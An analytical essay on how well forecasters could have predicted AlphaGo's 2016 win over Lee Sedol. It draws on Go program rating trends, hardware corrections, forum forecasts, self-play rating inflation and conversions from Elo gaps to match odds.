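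The first window gives the right year, but a forecaster in 2015 had no good reason to ignore the three most recent results. The flat stretch did not prove that programs had reached a limit, since they had also stalled in the late 1990s before a new method restarted progress. A window long enough to include that earlier stall gives an answer in between. Goliath beat young amateur 5-dans with a 17-stone handicap in 1991, which by Wedd's rules puts it 17 stones below DolBaram in March 2015. At that rate of about 0.7 stones a year, a program 3.5 stones behind would catch up around 2020.

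Brundage doubted that an extrapolation made at any point in these years would have put the crossover ten or more years away. This record supports him for most windows. But the extrapolated dates vary so widely that a forecast made in mid-2015 should have given a range from about 2016 to the mid-2020s, with the years around 2020 the most likely.

### Neural networks in other programs

Signs that the plateau was ending appeared while AlphaGo was still secret. On 3 and 4 October 2015, the weekend before AlphaGo began playing Fan Hui, a new program called nlp came third at a tournament in Japan, apparently in the event on the small 9×9 board. According to computer-go.info's *2015 CGF Open* (2015), nlp used a neural network and always played the network's first choice.

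Facebook's program, darkforest, was better evidence. From November 2015, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu reported that a version using a neural network without search held a steady 3-dan rank on KGS. The Edinburgh network published at the start of that year was estimated at 4 or 5 kyu, six or seven ranks lower. A version with tree search, darkfmcts3, settled at 5 dan. By Brundage's account, this was two or three ranks above the program's level a few months earlier. Darkfmcts3 came third of eight programs, behind Zen and DolBaram, at the *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016) on 10 January.

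The first clear advance on the old record came on 28 January 2016, when Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, became the first program to reach 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks. Members of Life in 19x19 were cautious at first, since most of its rated games were handicap games against weaker players. Within three days it had beaten two 6-dans, two 7-dans and two 8-dans, one of them the European professional Pavol Lisý, though it did not have to give Lisý any komi. It ran on a single server with two processors.

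By the end of 2015, these results probably should have changed a forecast, but only by a few years. Darkforest's rapid rise was mostly catching up, since its 5-dan rank was still below the level Zen had reached in 2012. Games against professionals also showed no improvement yet. In November 2015, DolBaram lost to a 7-dan professional with a four-stone handicap and again with five stones, and won only with six.

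The new method was a stronger reason to update. A network that played at 3 dan without search clearly had something that Monte Carlo programs lacked, and after the last new method, programs had improved by about a stone a year for several years. At that rate, they would close the remaining gap of 3.5 stones in about 2019. This would have been a sensible revision for someone who had expected the early 2020s, but it was still three years later than the actual match in Seoul.

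Zen19X's promotion came a day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, too late to help forecasters, who could learn far more about the coming match from AlphaGo's own results. The other programs were also still well behind AlphaGo. On 23 March 2016, eight days after the match with Lee ended, Zen and darkforest each received a three-stone handicap against the 9-dan Koichi Kobayashi, and only Zen won.

Extending the trend also meant assuming that individuals and small teams would keep doing most of the work, as they had for decades. But Brundage cites the game-AI developer Alex Champandard, who recalled that experts at a gathering about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

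## Correcting the trend for hardware, data and effort

AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and Google's data centres. Brundage argued in the February 2016 blog post that comparing AlphaGo with programs by individuals and small teams mixes up the effect of better algorithms with the effect of greater resources. A forecaster who wants to know whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend should first correct for the difference in resources.

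### Brundage's argument

Brundage's main concern was hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, which Brundage believed was far more computing power than anyone had reported for a Go program before. The same program's rating ranged from about 2,200, an amateur level, on the least hardware to well over 3,000, a professional level, on the most. Brundage therefore suggested separately tracking the best play that a small team can get from a small computer, as with Crazy Stone, and the best play that a large team can get from a large cluster, as with AlphaGo.

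AlphaGo also learned from a lot of data, which DeepMind had collected from human games on the KGS server. Brundage thought this might have contributed to its strength, but he had not looked closely at what other programs had learned from. As for effort, only one or two people at Facebook worked on darkforest. DeepMind's team was closer in size to the one behind Deep Blue, and it included the computer Go experts David Silver and Aja Huang.

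Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was impressive but somewhat less sudden than it looked. It was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but forecasters could have expected some jump if a rich company took up the problem. Brundage wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo was ahead of a properly adjusted trend, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

The project's timing also mattered. Brundage thought that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program on the computers of 10 or 20 years earlier. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have let the program go from amateur to superhuman in one jump. On this view, a field that goes longer without a large investment will make a larger jump when it gets one.

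### How much of the lead came from the cluster?

Brundage did not estimate the size of the correction, but suggested measuring it by running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) had already reported the reverse experiment, running AlphaGo on less hardware, in their *Nature* paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. In their tournament, each program had about five seconds a move. Every program except the cluster version of AlphaGo ran on a single machine, with the best hardware configuration it could use.

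| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, cluster | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 1,888 |

AlphaGo's cluster version led Crazy Stone by 1,211 points and its single-machine version led by 961, so the cluster accounted for only about a fifth of the lead. The single-machine version also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones.

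These results considerably weaken the hardware part of Brundage's argument. Silver and colleagues also switched off both neural networks on the single machine, which left the GPUs unused. AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's.

Training all the networks, however, took Silver and colleagues about a month on 50 GPUs. That is about 1,450 GPU-days, not counting failed experiments or the value network's self-play games. Crazy Stone's lower rating is partly due to the lack of any such investment. Brundage's points about data and effort are therefore stronger than the one about the cluster.

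DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero by self-play alone, without human games. After 36 hours of training, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and it then beat that version 100–0, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). This result does not show how much human games helped the 2015 version, which did start from them.

### Elo points per doubling of hardware

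Silver and colleagues also measured AlphaGo's strength on eight hardware configurations, at two seconds a move. A search thread is one of the lines of play that the program explores at the same time. The last column is a calculation from their figures:

Elo per doubling = (new rating − old rating) / log2(new GPUs / old GPUs)

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Elo per doubling of GPUs since the row above |
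|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | – |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 42 |

More than half of the 987-point range that impressed Brundage came from adding a second GPU. A single GPU probably could not keep up with 40 search threads, and a developer would not need Google's resources to buy another. The small gain from 8 to 64 GPUs is also misleading, because the number of search threads fell from 40 to 12 in the same step.

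The last four rows are easier to interpret, since threads, CPUs and GPUs all grew by roughly the same factor. The number of GPUs rose from 64 to 280, which is 2.13 doublings, and the rating rose by 231 points, or about 108 per doubling. The last step gained only about 42 points per doubling.

The choice between these two rates greatly affects the forecast. AlphaGo's October rating was about 380 points below Lee Sedol's. If each doubling of hardware adds b points, closing that gap with hardware alone takes 2^(380/b) times as much hardware. At 108 points per doubling, DeepMind would have needed about 11 times as much, or 2,000 GPUs. At 42 points, it would have needed roughly 500 times as much, or about 90,000 GPUs. Google could plausibly have found 2,000 GPUs for a week in March, but not 90,000.

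The lower rate looks like the better guide, since the gains shrank with each step, but the data behind it are weak. In direct games, the 280-GPU version beat the 176-GPU version 53% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 67%. In Elo terms, that interval runs from a 78-point advantage for the smaller version to a 123-point advantage for the larger. The 112-GPU version won 64% of its games against the 176-GPU version, despite its lower rating. The ratings are based on games against several opponents, so they are more reliable than any one pairing, but they still don't show whether the next doubling was worth 42 points or 108.

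The single-machine results are better evidence of diminishing returns. With the hardware fixed at 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, going from one search thread to two added 190 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 89. A forecaster in February 2016 should have doubted that DeepMind could reach Lee Sedol's level just by adding machines.

All of these figures concern playing compute. Every row used the same trained networks, so the table doesn't directly show the effect of training them for longer or making them bigger. Silver and colleagues did test a policy network that was a third wider than the standard one. It beat the standard network 67% of the time when both played without search, a gap of about 120 points. In the full program its win rate fell to 55%, a gap of 35 points, because a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position. Better training could clearly help, but this one comparison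 is far too little evidence to forecast how much DeepMind would gain by March.

### What hardware did AlphaGo use in Seoul?

During the match, Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo was using about as much computing power as it had against Fan Hui, and Wikipedia says the same. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* reported 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, but took these numbers from the *Nature* paper, which described the October version. *The Economist*'s higher figure exactly matches the largest configuration in that paper, so it may also have come from there rather than from new information about the Seoul match.

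None of these reports mentioned the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google revealed two months later. Jouppi (2016) wrote in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that the TPUs had allowed AlphaGo to look further ahead. DeepMind (2017) later reported that AlphaGo had used 48 TPUs, compared with 176 GPUs for the version that played Fan Hui.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) allows a rough conversion between TPUs and GPUs. It timed six of Google's neural networks on a TPU and on one of the two chips in an Nvidia K80, a common GPU card of the period. Two were convolutional networks, the type AlphaGo used, and one of these was AlphaGo's. The TPU ran them 25 and 26 times as fast as the GPU chip. By that measure, 48 TPUs were equivalent to about 1,200 GPU chips, or seven times what AlphaGo had in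 October. But Silver and colleagues did not name their GPU model. If their GPUs were twice as fast as the K80 chip, the increase was only three- or fourfold.

The hardware shrank if measured by power. DeepMind put the chips' rated power at over 40,000 watts for the October version and about 10,000 for the Seoul version. Search speed would be a better measure, but the published figures are vague. Silver and colleagues wrote only that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, which suggests that AlphaGo examined at most about 100,000. Okun, reporting on a 2017 talk by David Silver, put the Seoul version at 100,000 moves a second. These figures are too rough to show whether search speed increased greatly or not at all.

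AlphaGo could probably run its networks several times as fast in Seoul as in October, on fewer chips and less electricity. "About the same" may have been a fair description of the cluster's overall size or search speed, but it would have misled a forecaster about the chips. At the two rates above, a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings, would add about 120 to 300 points. The published ratings of the two versions differ by 595 points, so new hardware could explain a fifth to a half of the improvement. It would explain less if DeepMind also made the networks larger and slower to run.

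### Computing power and the long-run trend

Thompson and colleagues based their slope of 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power on many of the games used in the last section, including those in Nick Wedd's record. They worked out the program's rank from each opponent's rank and the handicap, then converted it to Elo on the European Go Federation's scale. They measured computing power in operations per second during play.

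The computing power used by Go programs grew by 95% a year. Given the estimated slope of playing strength against computing power, which has a standard error of 24, that growth corresponds to about 71 of the 84 points a year that programs gained on average from the 1970s onwards.

This probably overstates the contribution of hardware, because the slope also reflects some of the effect of better methods. Grace separated the two and found that, across six fields, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Hardware would then account for half to two thirds of the total, with Go at the lower end. Thompson and colleagues trace 49% of the variation in Go ratings to computing power, which happens to be close to Grace's half, but their figure describes differences between individual programs.

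AlphaGo is one of the weaker points in Thompson and colleagues' data. They acknowledge that they do not know how many processors it used. To compare it with Deep Blue, they added 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs. This probably double-counts the chips that ran the networks, since the TPUs seem to have replaced the GPUs.

Their slope still allows a rough version of the correction Brundage wanted. Jouppi and colleagues found that on networks like AlphaGo's, one K80 chip was 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast as an 18-core Intel processor, or equivalent to 29 to 49 cores, so counting each GPU as 50 CPUs is generous. On that count, the October cluster had about 310 times as much hardware as Crazy Stone, which would add 610 points. The actual lead was 1,211 points. Playing hardware therefore accounts for at most about half of the lead, and the rest must come from better methods, training compute, data and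 the team's skill. This split is approximate because the two point figures come from different rating scales.

### Forecasting the spending

Anyone can make this correction now, because DeepMind published the size of its cluster. Before the announcement, a forecaster who extended the trend of earlier programs was in effect predicting that nobody would use hundreds of times as much hardware as Crazy Stone. To make the correction, the forecaster would have had to predict that someone was about to do so.

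The average growth of 95% a year in computing power was a poor guide to what any one team would use. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, a typical program's computing power differed from the trend line for its year by a factor of eight or nine. The cost of the hardware peaked in 2008, when MoGo's developers borrowed supercomputers in the hope of beating a professional, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. A curve fitted to the years between would not have predicted the second peak.

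Predicting AlphaGo's hardware would have required information from outside Go. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google decided to build the TPU after a 2013 projection that voice search could double the computing its data centres needed. Engineers designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, and it ran in Google's data centres for more than a year before the public heard of it. Jouppi compared its advantage in performance per watt to about seven years of normal progress in chips.

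Brundage proposed publishing regular forecasts for different levels of hardware, data and effort. For example, if hardware grows 95% a year, a 310-fold increase takes about eight and a half years. If hardware contributes half a stone a year, as Grace's figures imply, a project with that much extra hardware would have gained a little over four stones at once. In mid-2015 the best programs were about three and a half stones behind an ordinary 9-dan. A forecaster could then have said that programs would probably catch up around 2020 if spending continued as before, but could catch up almost immediately if a company like Google made a serious attempt.

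This example uses growth figures from 2022 and assumes that a sudden increase in hardware helps as much as a gradual one. MoGo's 2008 win suggests that it helps less. MoGo ran on 3,200 cores, yet the win placed it nearly nine stones below a 9-dan by Wedd's rules, no better than Crazy Stone that year. The forecaster would also have had to estimate the probability that a large company would try. Google's purchase of DeepMind and the Go paper of December 2014 were reasons to raise that estimate, but neither revealed a budget.

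General forecasts of AI spending would have helped only a little. Carey later extrapolated the cost of the largest AI experiments, but such a trend can't show which problem a company will spend the money on.

The wording of the milestone determines how much this matters. OpenAI has observed that a new capability typically takes a great deal of computing power at first and much less later. AlphaGo Zero needed only 4 TPUs to beat the version that had used 48 in Seoul. A forecast of when a home computer will beat a top professional can rely mainly on the trend for small machines. But if the milestone is a win by any program, it is met as soon as the biggest spender succeeds, which in 2015 depended on decisions inside a single company.

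## Projecting AlphaGo's gains from October 2015 to March 2016

DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo on 27 January 2016 showed that a large company had taken up Go. Outsiders then had to guess how much the program would improve in the five months between its games against Fan Hui and its match with Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues had rated the October version at 3,140. Lee's rating was about 3,520 on Go Ratings, a website that rates professionals from their results. AlphaGo had to gain about 380 points to draw level, or 76 a month, whereas Go programs as a whole had been gaining about 84 points a year.

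### How firm was the 380-point gap?

Only ten games connect AlphaGo's rating to human ratings. Silver and colleagues first rated AlphaGo in a tournament among programs. They then set Fan Hui's rating at 2,908, his Go Ratings figure at the time, and added the results of all ten of his games against AlphaGo, ignoring differences in time controls. AlphaGo had won eight of them. An 80% score corresponds to a 241-point lead under the Elo formula, close to the 232-point gap between AlphaGo's 3,140 and Fan Hui's 2,908.

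AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, but with so few games the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 49% to 94%. It could therefore have been anywhere from level with Fan Hui to nearly 490 points above him, and the gap to Lee could have been as small as 120 points or as large as 620. The estimate also depends on which games are counted. AlphaGo won the five informal games only 3–2, which implies a lead of 70 points. It won all five formal games, which were slower and so closer to the conditions planned for Seoul.

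Fan Hui's rating was also uncertain. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a thread on the Life in 19x19 forum, a member called emeraldemon pointed out that Go Ratings had only 11 of Fan's games, the latest from December 2014. By 15 February 2016 the site had added three wins and raised his rating to 3,013. If AlphaGo's rating rises with Fan's, the gap to Lee shrinks to about 275 points without any improvement in the program. The gap probably should not shrink much further this way, since nearly all the other Western professionals on the list had ratings below 3,000.

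### Extending AlphaGo's own progress

Some members of the forum tried to work out how fast AlphaGo was improving. Uberdude put it at about amateur 3 dan in February 2015, on the basis of a talk that another member had attended, and at European 8 dan or more in October. Uberdude did not calculate what would follow by March. The missing step is simple:

(8 − 3) dan / 8 months × 5 months = 3.1 dan

In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, published on 30 January, pookpooi (2016) projected AlphaGo's strength in March. The projection started from the same 3 dan, a figure pookpooi attributed to Hassabis's former Go teacher, and assumed AlphaGo was 9 dan in October. If AlphaGo kept improving at a constant rate, it would reach about 13 dan by March and beat Lee 5–0. If progress levelled off, it would reach about 11 dan and the match could go either way, though pookpooi would bet on AlphaGo to win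 3–2. Exponential growth, which pookpooi thought unlikely, would take it beyond 14 dan.

After the match, DeepMind reported that the Seoul version won more than half of its games against the October version while giving it three to four handicap stones. If one stone equals one amateur rank, this agrees with both calculations, since pookpooi's constant rate gives 3.75 ranks in five months. The 4–1 score also fell between pookpooi's two main scenarios.

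This seems to be the only public forecast from before the match that explicitly extended AlphaGo's own earlier gains. No such forecast from inside DeepMind is known. But the forecast's success is weak evidence for the method. Pookpooi offered it "just for fun", and Uberdude, whose figures give an equally good answer, expected diminishing returns. Two data points cannot show whether the rate of progress is changing, and both of these were guesses. Pookpooi acknowledged that the February program might have been 4 dan on the KGS server. A rise from 4 dan to 8 dan in eight months would project to a gain of only 2.5 ranks by March.

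The October rank was probably too low. On a single machine, AlphaGo had won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, a 6-dan program, while giving it four stones. That suggests AlphaGo was 10 dan or stronger. Projecting forward from a rise from 3 dan to 10 dan gives a further 4.4 ranks by March. That is more than DeepMind reported, so a better estimate of the October rank would have made the forecast worse.

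Using Elo ratings changes the result again. In Silver and colleagues' tournament, the 2-dan program Pachi was rated 1,298, and the two 6-dan programs averaged about 1,910. Interpolating between them gives a 3- or 4-dan program a rating of about 1,450 to 1,600. To rise from there to 3,140 in eight months, AlphaGo would have had to gain 190 to 210 points a month. Another five months at that rate would bring it to between 4,100 and 4,200, about 400 points above the 3,739 that DeepMind later gave the Seoul version.

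Part of the gain before October also came from steps that DeepMind could take only once. Uberdude suspected that the early program combined a policy network with tree search, and that the value network came later. The single-machine version of AlphaGo was rated 2,890 with its value network and 2,416 without it, a difference of about 470 points. Another forum member, Mike Novack, objected that nobody outside DeepMind knew whether the February and October versions had run on the same hardware. Anyone who extended the eight-month rate assumed that DeepMind would keep finding improvements of this size.

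### Borrowing a rate from other programs

Kai Laskos, a member of a computer chess forum, avoided these problems by using the growth rate of earlier Go programs. In the thread *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, Laskos noted that a decade earlier, new Go programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had typically gained 200 to 300 points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo would gain only 80 to 125 points in five months and would close a 380-point gap sometime between January and September 2017. Laskos said he would bet on AlphaGo beating Lee in 2017, but was not sure about March 2016.

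Another member, Rein Halbersma, replied that Google could easily use 10 or 100 times as much computing power in Seoul. Laskos then said that better networks and more training would almost certainly add at least 100 points, and ten times the hardware another 200. Laskos would bet on Lee if AlphaGo used the same hardware, but thought AlphaGo was the safer bet with ten times as much.

This forecast was the more careful one, because it gave a rate and a reason for it and separated training from hardware, but it was much less accurate. By DeepMind's later ratings, AlphaGo gained 595 points, of which new hardware could explain perhaps a fifth to a half. The rest, roughly 300 to 475 points, is about three to five times Laskos's minimum for networks and training. The older programs were the obvious comparison, but small teams had built them and they did not learn from their own games.

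### What DeepMind knew

DeepMind could test each new version of AlphaGo against the last, so it did not have to extrapolate. According to GeekWire, Hassabis said at a conference in February 2016 that most Go players gave AlphaGo very little chance but did not realize "how much our system has improved". GeekWire described the improvement as exponential but gave no figures to support this. Hassabis told The Korea Times (2016) that the team had concentrated on better algorithms rather than more hardware.

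Outsiders could learn from these remarks that AlphaGo had improved, but not by how much. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers, explained in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the games against Fan Hui had shown the team how strong the program was in October. Internal tests since then had made them confident, but even they had not measured the new version against a human of Lee's strength. "No one expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did," Maddison said.

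### Would progress level off?

Lee Sedol had looked at the October games and judged AlphaGo slightly weaker than himself. According to the Associated Press's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016), he thought it had not had enough time to improve by March, though he was less sure how he would do a year later. Many people shared this forecast about the rate of progress.

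Some appealed to the history of Go programs. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, seigenblues observed that the programs had advanced in large jumps separated by long plateaus, and asked why anyone expected six months of steady progress this time. The record up to 2015 fits this pattern, but it consists mostly of programs whose developers had already exploited the main benefits of a new method. AlphaGo was new, and programs had kept improving quickly for several years after the previous jump, in 2006.

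A forecaster on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave a more specific reason, citing a video commentary by the professional Myungwan Kim. Kim had argued that AlphaGo needed games against 9-dan professionals to reach their level, and that its strength would plateau if it mostly played against itself. The worry is reasonable, because a program that learns only from its own games may never meet the moves that would expose its weaknesses. Kim also thought AlphaGo still had trouble timing its moves and judging how the value of stones changed.

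Silver and colleagues' paper, however, contained evidence against an early plateau. The value network was trained on games played by the policy network alone, which played only at a decent amateur level, far below the full AlphaGo program. DeepMind could generate better training games by having the full program play them. A reader of the paper in January could have seen this, though not how many points it would add.

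The same Good Judgment Open forecaster pointed out that chess computers took nine years to get from their first win over an International Master to beating Kasparov, and called five months for a similar step in Go "really ambitious". The two steps are similar in size. Chess programs typically gained 50 points a year, which comes to 450 points over nine years. But the chess precedent reflects the long-run trend of a whole field rather than the progress of a single project. AlphaGo had gained more than 450 points in the eight months before October, even on cautious assumptions about where it started.

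Like Lee Changho, another participant took the challenge as a sign of DeepMind's confidence. The participant noted that DeepMind offered a $1 million prize and announced in late January that the match would be in early March, when it could have waited until April or May to give the program more time.

The match date is better evidence of what DeepMind expected than the $1 million prize. Uberdude called that sum "pocket change" for Google, which had paid $400 million for DeepMind, and thought the announcement had already earned more than that in publicity. DeepMind may also have had a reason to hurry, since Facebook was working on a rival program, and a member of the chess forum suspected that Google was gambling on being first. So DeepMind might have accepted a match it expected to lose, but it is hard to see why it would have rushed into one it expected to lose badly.

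A forum member called Firebrand asked why DeepMind had chosen October to play Fan Hui. If DeepMind had waited until AlphaGo stopped improving, the program had probably learned most of what it could, and March would bring only small gains. If Google had set a deadline, perhaps because of Facebook, AlphaGo might still have been improving rapidly. Firebrand did not know which was true and declined to guess. The October rating is the same in both cases, but the second would justify projecting a much larger gain by March.

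### A rating of 4,500 or 3,739?

Measuring the improvement was difficult even after the match. In March 2016 DeepMind published a chart that rated the Seoul version at about 4,500, with a warning that the ratings came from self-play. In October 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* rated the same version at 3,739. AlphaGo had gained about 1,360 points since October 2015 by the first figure and 595 by the second.

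The higher figure does not fit the match. A player rated 4,500 would win 99.6% of games against one rated 3,520, and would have less than a 2% chance of losing any of five games. In the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!*, RobertJasiek argued that a program so far above the best humans would not have lost a game to Lee. Uberdude calculated that even a rating of 4,000 would have given AlphaGo a 78% chance of winning 5–0, but acknowledged that AlphaGo lost the fourth game through a single move far below its usual standard, so it might have been stronger in most positions than the score suggests.

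Self-play inflates ratings because the Elo system adds rating gaps together even when they were measured against different opponents. Suppose a new version beats the old one 90% of the time, a gap of about 380 points. The new version has learned from games by closely related programs, so it may be especially good at exploiting their mistakes. Humans make different mistakes, so the gain against a human may be only 200 points. If developers rate each version against the one before, the excess accumulates. DeepMind numbered the October version 13 and the Seoul version 18, so the excess could have accumulated over several versions.

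The 2017 paper included AlphaGo's results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the rating calculation because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". This makes AlphaGo's rating of 3,739 more realistic, but it also means the rating partly reflects the match result. Winning four games out of five implies a lead of 241 points over Lee, and 3,739 is 219 points above Lee's 3,520. A forecaster therefore can't use this rating to independently confirm a projection of the match.

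The handicap games between the two versions are a partial check. In Silver and colleagues' tournament, four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458, or about 115 to 150 points a stone. At that rate, three to four stones are worth 340 to 600 points. Silver and colleagues also equate one amateur dan on KGS with about 230 points, which gives 690 to 920 points if one stone equals one dan. Both ranges are well below 1,360. But programs can play oddly in handicap games, and Uberdude would have preferred to see AlphaGo give four stones to Fan Hui.

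| Estimate of AlphaGo's gain, October to March | Points | Points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to draw level with Lee | 380 | 76 |
| Laskos's growth rate, before the match | 80–125 | 17–25 |
| Forum ranks converted to Elo and extended | 960–1,060 | 190–210 |
| Handicap games, at 115–150 points a stone | 340–600 | 70–120 |
| DeepMind's 2016 chart, from self-play | about 1,360 | about 270 |
| DeepMind's 2017 rating, including human matches | 595 | 119 |

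Self-play inflation could have badly misled a forecaster inside DeepMind. If self-play tests overstated gains by a constant factor of 1,360/595, or about 2.3, a version that had really gained 200 points since October would have appeared to gain about 460. The team would have thought AlphaGo was ahead of Lee when it was still 180 points behind. DeepMind had no recent games against a top professional that could have exposed the error.

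### More than extra training

DeepMind changed several things at once, so the gain can't be described as just five months of extra training. The table combines the descriptions in DeepMind's two papers.

| | October 2015 | March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Games used to train the value network | The policy network against itself, without search | Fast games by AlphaGo against itself, with the procedure repeated several times |
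| Size of the networks | 192 filters per layer | 256 filters per layer |
| Length of training | About a month for all the networks | More iterations |
| Chips running the networks | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs |

The change to the value network is probably the most interesting for a forecaster. When AlphaGo supplies its own training games, a better program produces better games, which then train a better value network for the next round. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the mature form of this loop in *AlphaGo Zero*, where each round improves the program a little. The October version did not have this loop, so no measurement of its training could have shown how fast the loop would improve the program.

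DeepMind may also have had better human games to train AlphaGo on. A forum member gave the team a collection of professional games in December 2015, and Uberdude wondered whether AlphaGo would now learn from those instead of from games by strong amateurs on KGS. DeepMind did not mention new human data when it listed the main differences between the two versions.

DeepMind never published a test that added these changes one at a time, so outsiders can't divide the 595 points among them. Its later experiments suggest how much network design alone can matter. The team trained four networks on the same games and used each with the same search. Replacing the older type of network with a residual one, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600, so each change was worth more than the gap between AlphaGo and Lee.

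### Projecting from AlphaGo Zero's training curve

AlphaGo Zero's training is a cleaner test, because DeepMind fixed the method in advance and let the program learn without human intervention. The program started from random play and improved smoothly. It overtook the Seoul version of AlphaGo after 36 hours of playing only against itself, so self-play did not level off at the human level as Kim had feared. DeepMind stopped this first run after three days and 4.9 million games. It then trained a network twice as deep from scratch for 40 days and 29 million games, which reached a rating of 5,185.

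DeepMind gave no exact rating for the three-day program, but Uberdude (2018), in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, estimated it at about 4,350 from the published graphs. This estimate is precise enough to compare projections from different parts of the curve. For the start of training, the table uses the 431 rating of GnuGo, an old program. Training began from random play, which is much weaker than GnuGo, so the true early rate of improvement was even higher.

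| Stretch of training | Rating at start | Rating at end | Points a day | Straight-line projection to day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 36 hours | Below 431 | 3,739 | Over 2,200 | Over 88,000 |
| 36 to 72 hours | 3,739 | 4,350 | 407 | About 19,400 |
| Day 3 to day 40 | 4,350 | 5,185 | 23 | (actual rating 5,185) |

The early and middle projections are absurdly high. Projecting from the late stretch gives a modest gain of about 900 more points by day 80, but even that is probably too high, since the rate had presumably fallen below its 37-day average by the end of that stretch.

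Projecting from the logarithm of training time reduces the error, but the forecast is still too high. Going from 36 to 72 hours doubled the training time and added 611 points. Going from 3 to 40 days is another 3.7 doublings, which at 611 points each would lead to a rating of about 6,600. The actual gain was only 223 points per doubling. These figures are rough because they combine two runs with different networks, and the larger network needed more computation for every move. Even so, a forecaster could fit a sensible curve to the first three days and overshoot by about 1,400 points.

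In January 2016, outsiders did not know which part of such a curve AlphaGo was on. At AlphaGo Zero's middle rate, a program would gain 380 points in less than a day, and at its late rate in 17 days. AlphaGo had five months, so even the late rate would have been fast enough. But AlphaGo Zero used a much more efficient method, which DeepMind had not yet developed.

Progress from one version of AlphaGo to the next was much steadier than progress within a training run. From October 2015 to March 2016, AlphaGo gained 119 points a month by the 2017 ratings. The next major version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Its rating was 4,858, a gain of 112 points a month since March 2016. Someone who had known the first rate and extended it for ten months would have predicted 4,929, only 71 points too high.

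Nobody could have made that forecast at the time, because the ratings were not yet public. The agreement may also be partly luck, since it compares just two intervals. Master's rating of 4,858 may still contain some self-play inflation, because the calculation did not include its games against humans. Master also had a new network design and a new learning algorithm, so the second gain did not come simply from training the Seoul version for longer. Anyone extending a straight line through the ratings would have been assuming, correctly as it turned out, that DeepMind would again invent something as good.

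## Turning a projected rating into odds of winning

Depending on the method, a forecaster could project AlphaGo's March rating as anywhere from about 300 points below Lee Sedol's to more than 600 above it. The forecaster then had to turn that gap into a probability that AlphaGo would win at least three of the five games.

### From a rating gap to a match result

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution for the rating gap, with a central estimate and a standard deviation that reflects how wrong the estimate might be.
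2. For each possible gap, use the Elo formula to find p, AlphaGo's chance of winning a single game.
3. Convert each p into AlphaGo's chance of winning the match, using the formula below. Its three terms are the chances of winning 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0.
4. Average the match chances over all the possible gaps, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

P(match) = 10p^3(1 − p)^2 + 5p^4(1 − p) + p^5

If the forecaster knows the gap exactly, steps 2 and 3 are enough. AlphaGo's October rating was 380 points below Lee's, which makes p about 0.10. The three terms are 0.0083, 0.0005 and 0.00001, so AlphaGo would have a 0.9% chance of winning the match. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, first treating each gap as exact and then giving it a standard deviation of 200 points.

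| Rating gap | Basis | One game | Match, gap known | Match, standard deviation of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −380 | October rating, no improvement | 10% | 0.9% | 7% |
| −280 | Laskos's growth rate | 17% | 4% | 13% |
| 0 | Level with Lee | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +219 | DeepMind's 2017 rating | 78% | 92% | 81% |
| +620 | Forum ranks converted to Elo and extended | 97% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A five-game match favours the stronger player more than a single game does, so a player who wins 78% of games wins 92% of matches. Uncertainty about the rating gap moves the forecast closer to 50%. If AlphaGo's estimated rating is 380 points below its opponent's, its chance of winning the match is 7%. About two thirds of that comes from the possibility that AlphaGo is at least 250 points stronger than estimated, which has only about an 11% chance of being true.

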